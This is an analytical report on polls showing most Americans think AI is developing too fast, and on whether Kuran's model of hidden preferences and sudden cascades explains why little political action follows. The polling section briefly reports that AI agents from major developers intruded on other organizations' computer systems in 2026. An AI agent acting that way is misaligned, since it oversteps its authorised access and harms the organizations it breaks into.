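# Hidden, Weak or Low-Priority: Explaining Public Support for Slowing AI

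## Polls on slowing AI and the gap between opinion and action

Most adults in the United States tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, and a 47-country study found majority support for regulating it almost everywhere. Many Americans also say they favor slowing AI down or pausing work on its most powerful forms. Until 2026, very few of them had voted, donated, campaigned or protested for that reason, and Congress has passed no law to slow AI development. Such gaps between opinion and action also occur on other issues. They can have different causes, which lead to quite different expectations about whether the politics of AI could change suddenly.

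### How many Americans think AI is moving too fast

The most solid recent measurement comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The center surveyed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. Another 27% answered "about right", according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). NORC draws its respondents from a probability-based panel, whose members it recruits by random selection. Many cheaper online polls rely on volunteers, who may differ from other people in ways that weighting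 does not correct.

Earlier polls had nearly the same results. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23 for *Americans and AI 2026*. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov polled 1,604 adult citizens for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). In that poll, 65% said too quickly, 22% said about right and 1% said too slowly (YouGov, 2026).

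The "too fast" share seems to depend little on which other answers respondents are offered. Pew included an undecided option, which one person in six chose, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, yet the two "too fast" figures differ by only one point. Pew's undecided option apparently drew mostly from the other two answers, "about right" and "too slowly", which together received 35% in the AP-NORC poll and 21% in Pew's. The comparison is rough because the surveys were seven months apart and used different panels.

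The figure also moved little during 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in the months before October, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' computer systems, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for moderating the pace of development. Across that period the three readings were 63%, 65% and 64%. The majority predated the incidents, and although differences between pollsters could hide a small rise, there was no surge.

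Results vary more across polls with other wordings. Hendrix counted five national polls from 2026, each with its own question, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a lower figure from a September poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

Majorities in both parties say AI is moving too quickly, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, compared with 71% and 66% in the YouGov poll about four months earlier. Between the two polls, President Donald Trump came out against a slowdown, telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and some Republicans may have followed him. The drop among Republicans could also be partly noise, because the pollsters draw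 their samples differently and party subgroups have larger errors than the whole sample. Differences by age are no clearer. Fortune reported that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, while YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

A CBS News poll published on September 18, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*, asked what people want done about AI more directly than questions about its pace do. Its headline finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents were hopeful about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and on balance more pessimistic than optimistic.

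### Regulating, slowing, pausing and banning

A person who says AI is moving too fast may want a law, may want companies to restrain themselves, or may simply be uneasy. Regulating AI means setting rules for how companies build, test, sell or use it. Some of these rules, such as requiring companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, do not slow research. Slowing AI means adopting any policy that aims to reduce the pace of development, such as a limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model. A pause halts work on some class of systems for a set time or until developers or governments have met a condition. A ban forbids a kind of system indefinitely.

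Each of these demands is heavier than the last, so support should shrink from one to the next. Support for the first is high. In results from March 30, 2026, Quinnipiac (2026), a Connecticut university's polling institute, found that 74% of adults said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", up from 69% in April 2025. Only 13% thought it was doing enough. In a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

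Support for regulation is lower when the question is how strict the rules should be. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported in August 2026 that 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation. In polls about a month apart, Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government regulates AI too little, and Pew found that 63% thought AI is moving too quickly. If both are right, at least one adult in ten thinks the government regulates AI too little but doesn't think AI is moving too quickly.

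Poll figures for slowing AI vary far more, and question wording explains much of the variation. In January 2024, the polling firm Verasight gave respondents one argument that faster development would improve lives and enrich economies, and another that slower development would reduce safety risks. *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% sided with slowing down, 24% with speeding up, and 29% with neither. Only about half of those who wanted a slowdown favored it fully.

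In December 2025, Fox News gave voters a starker choice, and 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This is a weak test of support for slowing, because almost anyone can favor care, and every AI company would say it already takes care. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favored "slow, heavily regulated development", but people who wanted only the regulation also had good reason to agree.

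A pause does no worse in polls than a slowdown. Verasight asked 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025 about a proposal from "some experts" to temporarily pause the development of systems that outperform people at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. Strong supporters, at 36%, outnumbered strong opponents by about seven to one. A Future of Life Institute poll that year found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers had shown that the technology was safe.

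The most demanding proposal also won majority support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. Data for Progress, a polling firm, put the proposal to a sample of over 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans in favor. Because the question combined the pause and the ban, the poll does not show how much support each has on its own. A survey on superintelligence alone found a smaller majority. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that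 over half of US voters opposed companies building it.

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, and about two-thirds say yes to a pause, but fewer than half chose a plain slowdown in Verasight's 2024 poll. These answers make little sense as fixed positions on one scale, since anyone who wants to pause AI should also want it slower. Timing accounts for part of the difference, because the slowdown question is from early 2024 and the pause questions are from 2025 and 2026. The pause questions also include the condition "until stronger regulations are in place", which appeals to the large group who want regulation, and some of them may have heard the question as mostly about that. The pause questions also concern powerful future systems, which a person can oppose while happily using a chatbot, and 72% of adults in the Rutgers survey had used at least one major AI tool. In 2025,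 Verasight named experts in favor of a pause and gave no argument against it, whereas its 2024 respondents had heard both sides.

This last point applies beyond Verasight. The advocacy group AIPI (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June because, it said, pollsters had rarely measured the public's preferences on AI rules against the drawbacks of each option. It therefore paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. Most of the large majorities above come from questions that mentioned no drawbacks. AP-NORC's results hint at what people would weigh. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. However, respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to trade one off against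 another.

### Opinion outside the United States

The broadest international evidence concerns the regulation of AI rather than its pace. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in 47 countries by University of Melbourne researchers working with the accounting firm KPMG. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, including majorities in almost all of the countries, and only 43% considered their own country's existing laws sufficient. Support was higher for laws against AI-generated misinformation, which 87% wanted.

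Despite that agreement, attitudes differ widely between advanced and emerging economies. In advanced economies, 39% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Worry was the dominant emotion in many advanced economies, while optimism was dominant in emerging ones. People in advanced economies split almost evenly on whether the benefits outweigh the risks (38% thought so and 37% thought the reverse), while half of those in emerging economies saw more benefit than risk.

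China and India are among six countries where the researchers found consistently high use, trust and acceptance of AI, and people in such economies were also more likely to call existing safeguards adequate. Attitudes also vary within Europe. Norway, Switzerland and Latvia were comparatively favorable to AI among the advanced economies, as was Singapore.

The 70% therefore does not show that most people worldwide want to slow AI. An Indian respondent who trusts AI, uses it daily and wants a law against fake videos is counted in the 70%, and may well want AI to arrive faster. The gap between support for regulating AI and support for slowing it is probably wider in countries where most people are optimistic about AI than in the United States. The survey also came before the agent incidents of 2026.

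### The contrast with action

Despite these majorities, there have been few political results. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and the Sanders–Casar bill appeared only in September 2026, years after pollsters began to find majorities worried about AI. Mobilization, meaning organized or demanding political action such as voting on an issue, donating, campaigning or protesting, was rare in 2025 but is less so now. By the autumn of 2026, data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had become a prominent subject in major races, and protesters had gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco. In November, AI and its data centers mattered in some local contests and ballot measures. Not all of this activity reflects support for slowing AI, since people may vote against a data center because of electricity bills or noise.

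Some people may also not act because they see nothing useful to do. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans more, so a voter who cared about the issue had no obvious party to support. The Future of Life Institute found that very few Americans thought highly capable AI would never arrive, and that half expected AI at the level of human experts to come with minimal safeguards. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." As his case shows, someone can have a definite opinion and a personal stake but no plan to act, so inaction alone is weak evidence of what people think.

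### Hidden, weak or low-priority

Three explanations for the gap are in play:

- People may hide their support, like an employee who dislikes the boss's plan but praises it in the meeting because everyone else seems to like it.
- They may hold it weakly, like a shopper who tells a clipboard-holder that the town needs new street lamps and has forgotten the answer by the time the bus comes.
- They may hold it sincerely but rank it below other things, like a tenant who really does want the elevator fixed and still chooses an apartment by the rent.

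Whether support is hidden, weak or low-priority matters for forecasting sudden political shifts. If people are hiding what they want, a small event can set off a large change, because each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next, a process modeled by the economist Timur Kuran. This can happen without any change in private opinion, and it will surprise nearly everybody. If support is weak, there are no such hidden supporters to come forward. Support may grow after a frightening story and shrink after a well-funded campaign about China or jobs, and a 64% majority can lose a third of its members once a party leader takes a side. If support is sincere but low-priority, people will start to act when AI displaces inflation or health care among their worries. Forecasters can see that coming months before an election in polls that ask which problems matter most.

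## Kuran's model of hidden preferences and sudden cascades

Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist now at Duke University, developed his theory to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but sixteen months later he went into exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Once the monarchy had fallen, writers easily found reasons why its fall had been inevitable. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that many Iranians had come to dislike the Shah and had hidden this from the government, from its opponents and from one another.

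Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the same argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) extended it to India's caste system and to affirmative action in the United States. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he listed Brexit and the election of Donald Trump among the surprises that hidden preferences help to explain.

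### What a person weighs before speaking

In Kuran's 1989 model, a person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one, according to a passage from Kuran's 1995 book quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. Social pressure must be the reason for the difference. Voting by secret ballot for a second-choice candidate because the favorite cannot win is therefore tactical voting, not preference falsification. Someone who stays silent on a subject is only withholding an opinion, unless the people present take silence for agreement.

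The book names three payoffs that bear on what a person says in public. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, set them out in The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review with the same title as the book:

- Intrinsic utility is the benefit of getting the outcome one wants. ("Utility" is the economist's word for how good something is for a person.)
- Reputational utility is what a person gains or loses through other people's reactions.
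- Expressive utility is the satisfaction of speaking truthfully.

A teacher may dislike a reading program that the principal and most of her colleagues praise. Speaking up might get the program dropped and would spare her the discomfort of pretending, but she would probably lose some goodwill.

*Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) uses a numerical example to show how these payoffs can conflict. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a person wants 30 and would most enjoy saying 30, but other people would react best if she said 70. If she cares little about her reputation, she will say 30. If she cares little about self-expression and doubts that her voice affects the outcome, she will say 70. If she gives some weight to all of these payoffs, she will probably say a number in between.

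In a large population, one person's voice has almost no influence on policy, so the benefit of getting the policy she wants doesn't affect what she says. Kuran therefore left this benefit out of his 1989 model and kept only reputation and truthfulness, which he called integrity. Rasmusen pointed out that small groups are different, because people know that their words may decide the matter and may exaggerate or hide their views to sway it. Unlike a voter with an opinion about AI, the teacher may be in that position at a staff meeting of ten.

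Kuran's theory counts the benefit people get from being truthful about their preferences, unlike an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join a revolution as soon as they would gain more by joining. Some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he had fallen, whereas Tullock's theory implies that they would have switched sides at roughly the same time as his defeat grew likely. Kuran explains that the people who most strongly preferred the Shah would have suffered most from pretending otherwise.

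### From payoffs to thresholds

The 1989 model places every political position on a line from 0, the status quo, to 1, the change that the opposition wants. A person's private preference is a point *x* on that line. The share of the public that openly supports the opposition is *S*, which leaves 1 − *S* on the government's side. Kuran assumes that both camps treat independents so badly that everyone does best by joining one or the other. The person then compares two totals:

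- Backing the status quo pays f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*).
- Backing the opposition pays F(*S*) + N(*x*).

The functions f and F stand for the reputational rewards that each camp gives its supporters, and each grows with the size of the camp. N stands for the satisfaction of truthfulness, which grows as the public position gets closer to the private one. The person goes over to the opposition when its total is larger, that is, when

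N(*x*) − N(1 − *x*) > f(1 − *S*) − F(*S*).

The left side is how much more honest it feels to support the opposition, and the right side is how much reputation a person loses by doing so. The left side does not change when other people switch, while the right side shrinks as *S* grows. The person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the two sides are equal.

As an invented example, suppose that each camp's reputational reward is 10 points multiplied by its share of the public, and that complete honesty is worth 6 points, shrinking evenly to nothing for a complete lie. When nobody is in open opposition, a person who joins it loses 10 points of reputation. Every further 10% of the public that joins reduces that loss by 2 points, because the government camp's reward falls by one point and the opposition's rises by one. Someone at *x* = 1, who wants the full change, gains 6 points for honesty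 by joining, so they switch when the opposition reaches 20%. Someone at 0.75 gains only 3 points and waits for 35%. A person at 0.25, who mildly prefers the status quo, joins at 65%. She then falsifies her preference in the opposite direction, pretending to support a change that she doesn't want.

A committed opponent who valued honesty at 10 points would speak out alone. The 1989 model ignores such differences in character and lets people differ only in their private preferences. The 1991 version allows for them, as the article summary in *Now out of never* (Utopia You Are Standing In It) explains using the example of intellectuals, who may be less susceptible to social pressure. Two people who want the same thing can therefore have quite different thresholds, and an opinion poll that measures only what they want will miss the difference.

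### Ten people and one changed number

*Now out of Never* uses a society of ten people to show how much can depend on a single person's threshold, the share of the public that must openly oppose the government before that person will join. The ten thresholds are 0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The first person opposes the government whatever others do, so the opposition starts at 10%. The next two people would join at 20%, and the rest need a larger opposition still, so it stays at 10% indefinitely.

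Now lower person 2's threshold from 20 to 10 and leave the other nine people alone.

| Person | Threshold before | Threshold after | Opposition this person sees after the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Joins |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% | Joins |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% | Joins |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 30% | Joins |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | Joins |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Joins |
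| 7 | 60% | 60% | 60% | Joins |
| 8 | 70% | 70% | 70% | Joins |
| 9 | 80% | 80% | 80% | Joins |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% | Stays loyal |

Open opposition rises from 10% to 90%, although eight of the nine people now openly opposed have the same thresholds as before. The average threshold has fallen by one point, from 47 to 46. Someone who had counted open opponents the day before would have had no reason to expect this change.

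The outcome also depends on the spacing of the thresholds. If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, person 2 would still have joined, raising the opposition to 20%, but the next person would have needed 30% and the chain would have stopped. Kuran got this sensitivity from the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter and similar ideas of the economist Thomas Schelling. As *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) puts it, "One spark sputters; an identical spark starts a prairie fire." Kuran gave Mounk the example of Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who set off the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. Tens of others had burned themselves before him without that effect, but film of Bouazizi's case went viral, and enough Tunisians could relate to him.

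The potential for the jump existed in the ten-person society before person 2 changed. Kuran called this potential a latent bandwagon, and in this report it is called a latent cascade. Kuran's 1989 paper measures its size by taking the distance to the new resting point, subtracting the rise in expected support needed to get there, and dividing the result by the largest possible shift. The original group of ten scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the opposition could grow by 80 points if people came to expect it to be only 10 points larger than it is.

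What could start the chain? Kuran discussed three kinds of change:

- People's expectations can shift, for instance because a leader or an event reveals how many others secretly want change.
- The rewards and punishments can shift. Iranians found opposition safer after the Shah, anticipating pressure from President Jimmy Carter over human rights, loosened controls on the press and on trials.
- Private preferences can shift toward the opposition. In the 1989 model this prepares the ground but cannot start a revolution, because nobody is willing to go first. In the ten-person society, where person 1 is already out, a private grievance that lowered person 2's threshold would be enough.

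### What a cascade requires, and the East German case

A cascade of this kind depends on four conditions:

1. Many people's private and public preferences differ.
2. Speaking out is costly.
3. The cost falls as others speak out.
4. People cannot see one another's thresholds.

A cascade can happen in this model only if people hide their private preferences because speaking out is penalized, and the penalty falls as more people speak out. If the penalty stayed the same, each person would decide alone and no chain could form. The result also depends on people not knowing each other's thresholds. In the original group of ten, persons 2 and 3 each need 20%. If they knew this about each other, they could step forward together, since each would then be joining person 1 and the other, and the opposition would grow to 90% without any outside event. People also have to notice what others do. *An agent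 based model of centralized institutions* makes this a requirement for cascades and argues that information and communication technology therefore makes them easier.

East Germany in 1989 seems to have met all of these conditions. The summary of the 1991 paper in Utopia You Are Standing In It gives three reasons why most Eastern Europeans submitted to communist rule for so long. The authorities punished opponents, citizens had to show support in public, and few of them knew how many others shared their dislike. Officials also kept opinion research from the public. A footnote in *Now out of Never* quotes the Czechoslovak government's polling bulletin, which reminded researchers in every issue that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". In September 1989, demonstrations in Leipzig drew thousands of people. On October 9 about 70,000 marched, the security forces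 held back, and the following marches were larger. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

A drop in the risk of protesting could also help explain the speed of these events. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it doubtful that the Soviet army would step in, and protesters had succeeded in Poland and Hungary, both of which lowered the risk for everybody at once. In Kuran's terms, these changes lowered people's thresholds while the growing crowds met them, and the historical record makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Kopstein noted in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that rational-choice models of 1989 treat popular dissatisfaction as insufficient for mass rebellion and rely on intellectuals to mobilize people.

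Testimony gathered after a revolution is also unreliable, because people who were content under the old government have good reason to claim they always opposed it. Sunstein's review in The New Republic quotes a Hungarian who said, a year after the revolution, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Presumably some Communists had hidden their doubts for years and others had begun to hide their beliefs. The same problem would arise if American opinion on AI swung suddenly, since many people would then say they had wanted a slowdown all along. Evidence of hidden support is therefore much more useful if someone collects it before opinion shifts.

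### Ten people with nothing to hide

Suppose instead that ten people all want AI slowed and say so freely to neighbors, colleagues and pollsters. Nobody thinks less of them for it, so they have no reputational reason to falsify their preferences. Each will campaign or vote on AI only if it matters more to them than the cost of living, which all ten rate 8 out of 10 for importance. They rate AI 9, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. Only person 1 acts, so an observer counting activists would find 10%, the same as in Kuran's group.

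Then person 2 loses a job to an AI system, and her rating for AI goes from 6 to 9. She starts campaigning, which brings the active share to 20%. Person 3 sees this but still rates AI at 6 and the cost of living at 8. Nearly everyone else also rates the cost of living at 8, and AI lower than 6, so the active share stays at 20%. The change in one person makes only one person active, compared with eight in Kuran's group, because nobody here was waiting until enough others were active to feel safe.

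In the model's terms, each of the ten has a threshold of either zero or never. Person 1 acts whatever the others do, and before the job loss the other nine would not have acted even if everyone else had. *COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching version of the 1991 paper, calls people strategically interdependent only when what they prefer to do depends on what they expect others to do. By that test the ten share an opinion but are not interdependent.

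They could all still become active, but only if something changed for each of them. If prices settled and the cost of living fell to 4 on everyone's scale, five of the original ten would rank AI above it and act. This might happen quickly, since one event can change many people's priorities at once. But the size of the response would depend on how many people the event reached directly, whereas in Kuran's group an event that reached only person 2 was enough to start the cascade.

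Real people are less isolated than these ten. Someone who openly supports a slowdown may still wait for a campaign to grow before joining it, because a large campaign is more enjoyable or more likely to win. Rasmusen observed that people may also follow others because they trust their judgment, like diners in a Korean restaurant who let one member of the party choose the dishes. In both cases, each person who joins can draw in others without anyone having hidden their preferences, so rapid growth would not by itself show that a movement's members had been concealing their views.

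### What would have to be true of opinion on AI

Hidden preferences could explain the missing political action only if many people who want AI slowed talked or acted as if they wanted the opposite. A Republican, for example, might repeat President Trump's case against a slowdown to friends but vote for a slowdown in a secret referendum. The share of Republicans who say AI is moving too fast fell between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls. Such pretending could explain the drop, but a sincere change of mind or a difference between the pollsters would explain it just as well.

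For the model to apply to AI, people would also need private preferences definite enough to hide. The 1989 model takes private preferences as given. Sunstein, in The New Republic, thought this too simple, because few people form their views on public policy independently, and even their private judgments respond to facts and values that others assert in public. A voter whose opinion of AI comes from last week's news may have no different, truer opinion to hide. Asking that voter in complete privacy would then produce the same kind of answer.

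For Kuran's model to apply, people would have to face some penalty for speaking out about AI. Americans who complain about AI don't risk prison or death, as Iranians who spoke too early did. Social penalties can be enough, and the teacher with the unwanted reading program faced nothing worse. But when nearly two-thirds of adults say that AI is moving too fast, a person who says so at a barbecue will mostly hear agreement. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, let a reporter print his name and complained of being powerless, not of being afraid to speak. A penalty is more plausible for people whose income or career depends on companies or party leaders that favor fast development.

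The penalty would also have to shrink as more people spoke. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, compared it to a tax on saying what one thinks, which can disappear or even become a subsidy as people discover that others agree with them. On AI, the effect depends on who agrees. Thousands of marchers in San Francisco do little for an engineer whose manager decides on promotions, but ten colleagues signing the same letter might do a lot. Kuran partly allowed for this by giving people different weights, so that an army lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in an isolated region. A few well-placed people going public about AI could therefore matter more than a large rally. If the penalty comes from one powerful person who will not relent, it may hardly shrink at all.

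For a cascade to be latent, people would have to be unable to see how many others were ready to act. Kuran remarked that a citizen could find out other people's private preferences by polling them, but wouldn't, because polls take time and money and most of the benefit goes to others. Pollsters have now done this repeatedly for AI, and anyone can read the results. If fear of standing alone had been holding many people back, the published majorities should have encouraged them, since revealing hidden support is one way to start a cascade. Majorities of this size appeared in 2025, but little action followed that year. This is some evidence against a large latent cascade among the general public, but it isn't decisive, because people may not have seen the polls or may still misjudge what those around them think (pluralistic ignorance). Opinion polls also don't measure how many others would have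 to act before a person joined in.

Even if opinion on AI met all these conditions, a cascade would also require thresholds that were close enough together. At a company, one employee might speak out regardless of what colleagues did, while nobody else would until half of the others had. The dissenter would then remain alone for years, although most of the staff agreed. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested Kuran's model in simulations, treating revolutionary cascades as possible but rare and studying how their likelihood varies with what people know about each other. If cascades are similarly rare for opinion on AI, a forecaster with strong evidence of hidden support for slowing AI should still give a sudden cascade fairly low odds in any particular year.

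## Whether support that people tell pollsters can be hidden

When 64% of adults tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly, they are not hiding that opinion from AP-NORC. The main argument against the hidden-support explanation starts from this simple fact:

1. Preference falsification is misreporting under social pressure.
2. A poll is a fairly private setting, so there is little pressure to misreport there.
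3. In polls, majorities say that AI is moving too fast or that they favor a pause.
4. So most people who want AI slowed do not conceal it, at least from pollsters.

The third premise is the safest, since polls with different wordings lean the same way. It also means that at most about a third of adults could have believed AI was moving too fast and hidden it from pollsters, because only 35% of AP-NORC's respondents answered "about right" or "too slowly". The second premise is less certain. The conclusion also applies only to polls, because people who are honest with a pollster may still hide their views from others.

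### How private a poll is

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020) argues that people misreport on a sensitive question only if four conditions hold at once. The respondent must have somebody in mind whose reaction matters, think that this person could learn or guess the answer, have an idea of which answer the person wants, and expect some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence, for giving a different one. A woman filling in a web survey about AI alone at home may not have anybody in mind. All four conditions may hold if an interviewer telephones her while her husband, who sells AI software, is cooking beside her.

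People can also hide a view from themselves. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on misreporting, distinguishes three motives: fear of material consequences, worry about what others will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. Only the first two fit Kuran's definition. A programmer who can't admit even to himself that his new tools frighten him is not waiting for others to speak up first.

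People sometimes mislead pollsters. In a study of Ugandan firms that the atlas describes, 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax. Voting is a closer comparison to opinions about the pace of AI, because people who admit they didn't vote risk only some shame, whereas tax evasion is a crime. During Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview and checked their answers against official records. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web.

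Blair and colleagues collected 264 experiments that compared direct questions with the list experiment, a more private method. Some of the tests below also use it. Where researchers expected people to under-report something, direct questions gave estimates that were 3.5 percentage points too low on average, according to the article's *Errata*. Where they expected over-reporting, the estimates were 12 points too high on average, but many of those studies measured support for authoritarian governments. The average bias was close to zero for prejudice, which many researchers had assumed people hide.

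If Americans overstate their worry about AI by the full 12 points, the AP-NORC figure would drop from 64% to 52%, still a majority. If they understate it by 3.5 points, the true figure would be about 68%. The second premise therefore holds up reasonably well for the general public, although neither the 12-point nor the 3.5-point average comes from questions about AI.

### Frank with a pollster, guarded at work

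An accountant whose firm has spent heavily on AI might answer "too quickly" on a web survey on Sunday and praise the new software at a meeting on Monday. She is honest in the survey but falsifies her preferences at the meeting. An anonymous web form is closer to Kuran's secret ballot than to a conversation, so a poll that people answer honestly measures their private preferences and gives little evidence of whether their public preferences match.

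The objection that people aren't hiding a view they share with pollsters is valid, but it narrows the hidden-support explanation. People would have to be hiding their support in particular places, such as offices, party meetings and the AI industry. Staff in the AI industry also have other reasons to stay silent. In an AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, despite President Trump's stance. They were willing to tell a pollster, but the poll doesn't show what they would say at a county party dinner.

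Pollsters can measure this kind of reticence by asking about it. Re:Russia (2025), an analysis site, describes a survey that asked Russians for their view of the war in Ukraine and then whether they would discuss it with a fellow traveler who disagreed. Among opponents of the war, 77% would avoid the conversation, compared with 55% of supporters. The 22-point difference is the useful number because many people on both sides would rather not argue with strangers. The same two questions would work for AI, with a colleague in place of the traveler. If people who want AI slowed were no more reluctant to discuss it than people who want it faster, this objection would be much weaker.

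### Whether caution is the approved answer

Social pressure may also inflate support for slowing AI. If worrying about AI is the polite opinion, some people who like it may tell a pollster that it is moving too fast. The best-known evidence that people conceal a favorable attitude to AI comes from Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, who surveyed students about their own and their peers' use of AI.

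Their anonymous survey covered 338 undergraduates at the university, according to The Hechinger Report. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while about 90% said the average student did. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that students most often reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their median answer for other students was four to five days. He thought the true share of users was close to 90%, which would mean that about one user in three denied using it.

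The researchers asked a separate group of 98 undergraduates to explain why the answers differed. Most pointed to shame or fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. This is weak confirmation, because they were guessing at other people's motives. The researchers also allowed that students may overestimate their peers' use because AI is so visible on campus, just as they overestimate how much their peers drink.

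The wording may matter too. If 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user, so 90% could say that the average student uses it without anyone answering dishonestly. The gap in days per week is harder to explain this way, so some under-reporting remains likely, but the 30-point gap between 60% and 90% is probably an upper limit on it.

Imas also said that the bias could reverse in a workplace where managers encourage AI, because employees would exaggerate their use. Both objections may then be right, but in different settings. The same person could understate their AI use in a seminar and exaggerate it in a sales meeting, and a national poll would average the answers of people who feel opposite pressures.

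Hidden use of AI is also weak evidence of hidden enthusiasm for it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60. The parents could actually receive the subscription or the money, so answering just to be polite could leave them worse off. They offered about $11 more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did, an increase of over 60%. Yet 44% said they would prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI. That share was 57% among parents who had also read about a study in which students' test scores fell after they relied on AI, but these parents offered just as much for the subscription.

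These parents bought AI because they feared their child would fall behind, and they openly said they wished nobody had it. Support for a ban did not fall as the share of other teenagers using AI rose. The study recruited parents from an online platform and asked about schools, so it does not estimate national opinion on slowing AI. But it does show that widespread use of AI, even eager use, is not a sign that people are pretending when they tell pollsters they are worried.

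### Three tests

A survey can show which way any pressure runs by changing how private the answer is and keeping the question the same.

| Comparison | If people hide support for slowing AI | If caution is the approved answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone interviewer or web form | More support on the web form | More support with the interviewer |
| Named or anonymous answers | More support when anonymous | More support when named |
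| Direct question or list experiment | More support in the list experiment | More support in the direct question |

AP-NORC already interviews people online and by telephone, so comparing the two groups would give a first indication of whether the method affects their answers. But people who answer by telephone may be older or use the internet less, and those differences alone could produce a gap. The Norwegian researchers avoided this problem by assigning the method at random. With 1,000 people in each group, a poll on AI would have a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference, small enough to detect strong pressure but not slight pressure.

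For the second comparison, researchers would randomly promise some respondents anonymity and tell others that a named person or group will see their answers. The choice of audience matters because an employee may care much more about her manager having her name than about a university having it. As Bursztyn and colleagues discuss in their atlas, promising anonymity can backfire, because a respondent who reads three sentences about confidentiality may conclude that the question is dangerous.

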